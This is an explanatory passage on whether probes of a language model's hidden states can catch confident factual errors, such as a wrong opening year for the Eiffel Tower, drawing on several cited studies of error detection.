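The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1889, and its construction began in 1887. Suppose a model writes "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1887" and gives that year a probability of 95%. This false sentence differs from the true one only in the date, and 1887 is strongly associated with the tower.

The two sentences have identical hidden states up to the word "in", because attention excludes later positions. A probe at that point cannot tell which sentence the model will write. It can only estimate the risk of an error, and here that estimate would be low. If the model had instead split the probability between 1887 and 1889, the state would reflect that uncertainty, but the same state would sometimes produce the true date and sometimes the false one.

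The hidden states after a true date differ from those after a false one, and a probe can use the difference. The closest test is by Poulis and colleagues, who used false equations such as "37 + 15 = 49", with results off by no more than ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe separated true from false equations well when they had one operation, but much less well with two or three. A probe can thus detect a wrong number when the model can work out or recall the right one. If a model has stored 1889 as the tower's date but writes 1887 by chance, a probe could catch the error afterwards.

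If the model is confident because its weights link the opening to 1887, the hidden state after "1887" reflects successful recall, and the detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested do little better than chance on such errors. A probe might even give the true sentence the lower score, because 1889 conflicts with the date the model has stored. For an obscure bridge, the hidden state would more probably show that the model was guessing, but a detector would also flag a guess that happened to be correct.

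A sentence encoder would place the two sentences about the tower very close together. The method of Ricco and colleagues might still separate them, once someone who already knew that the answer is 1889 had marked 30 to 50 answers to the same question.
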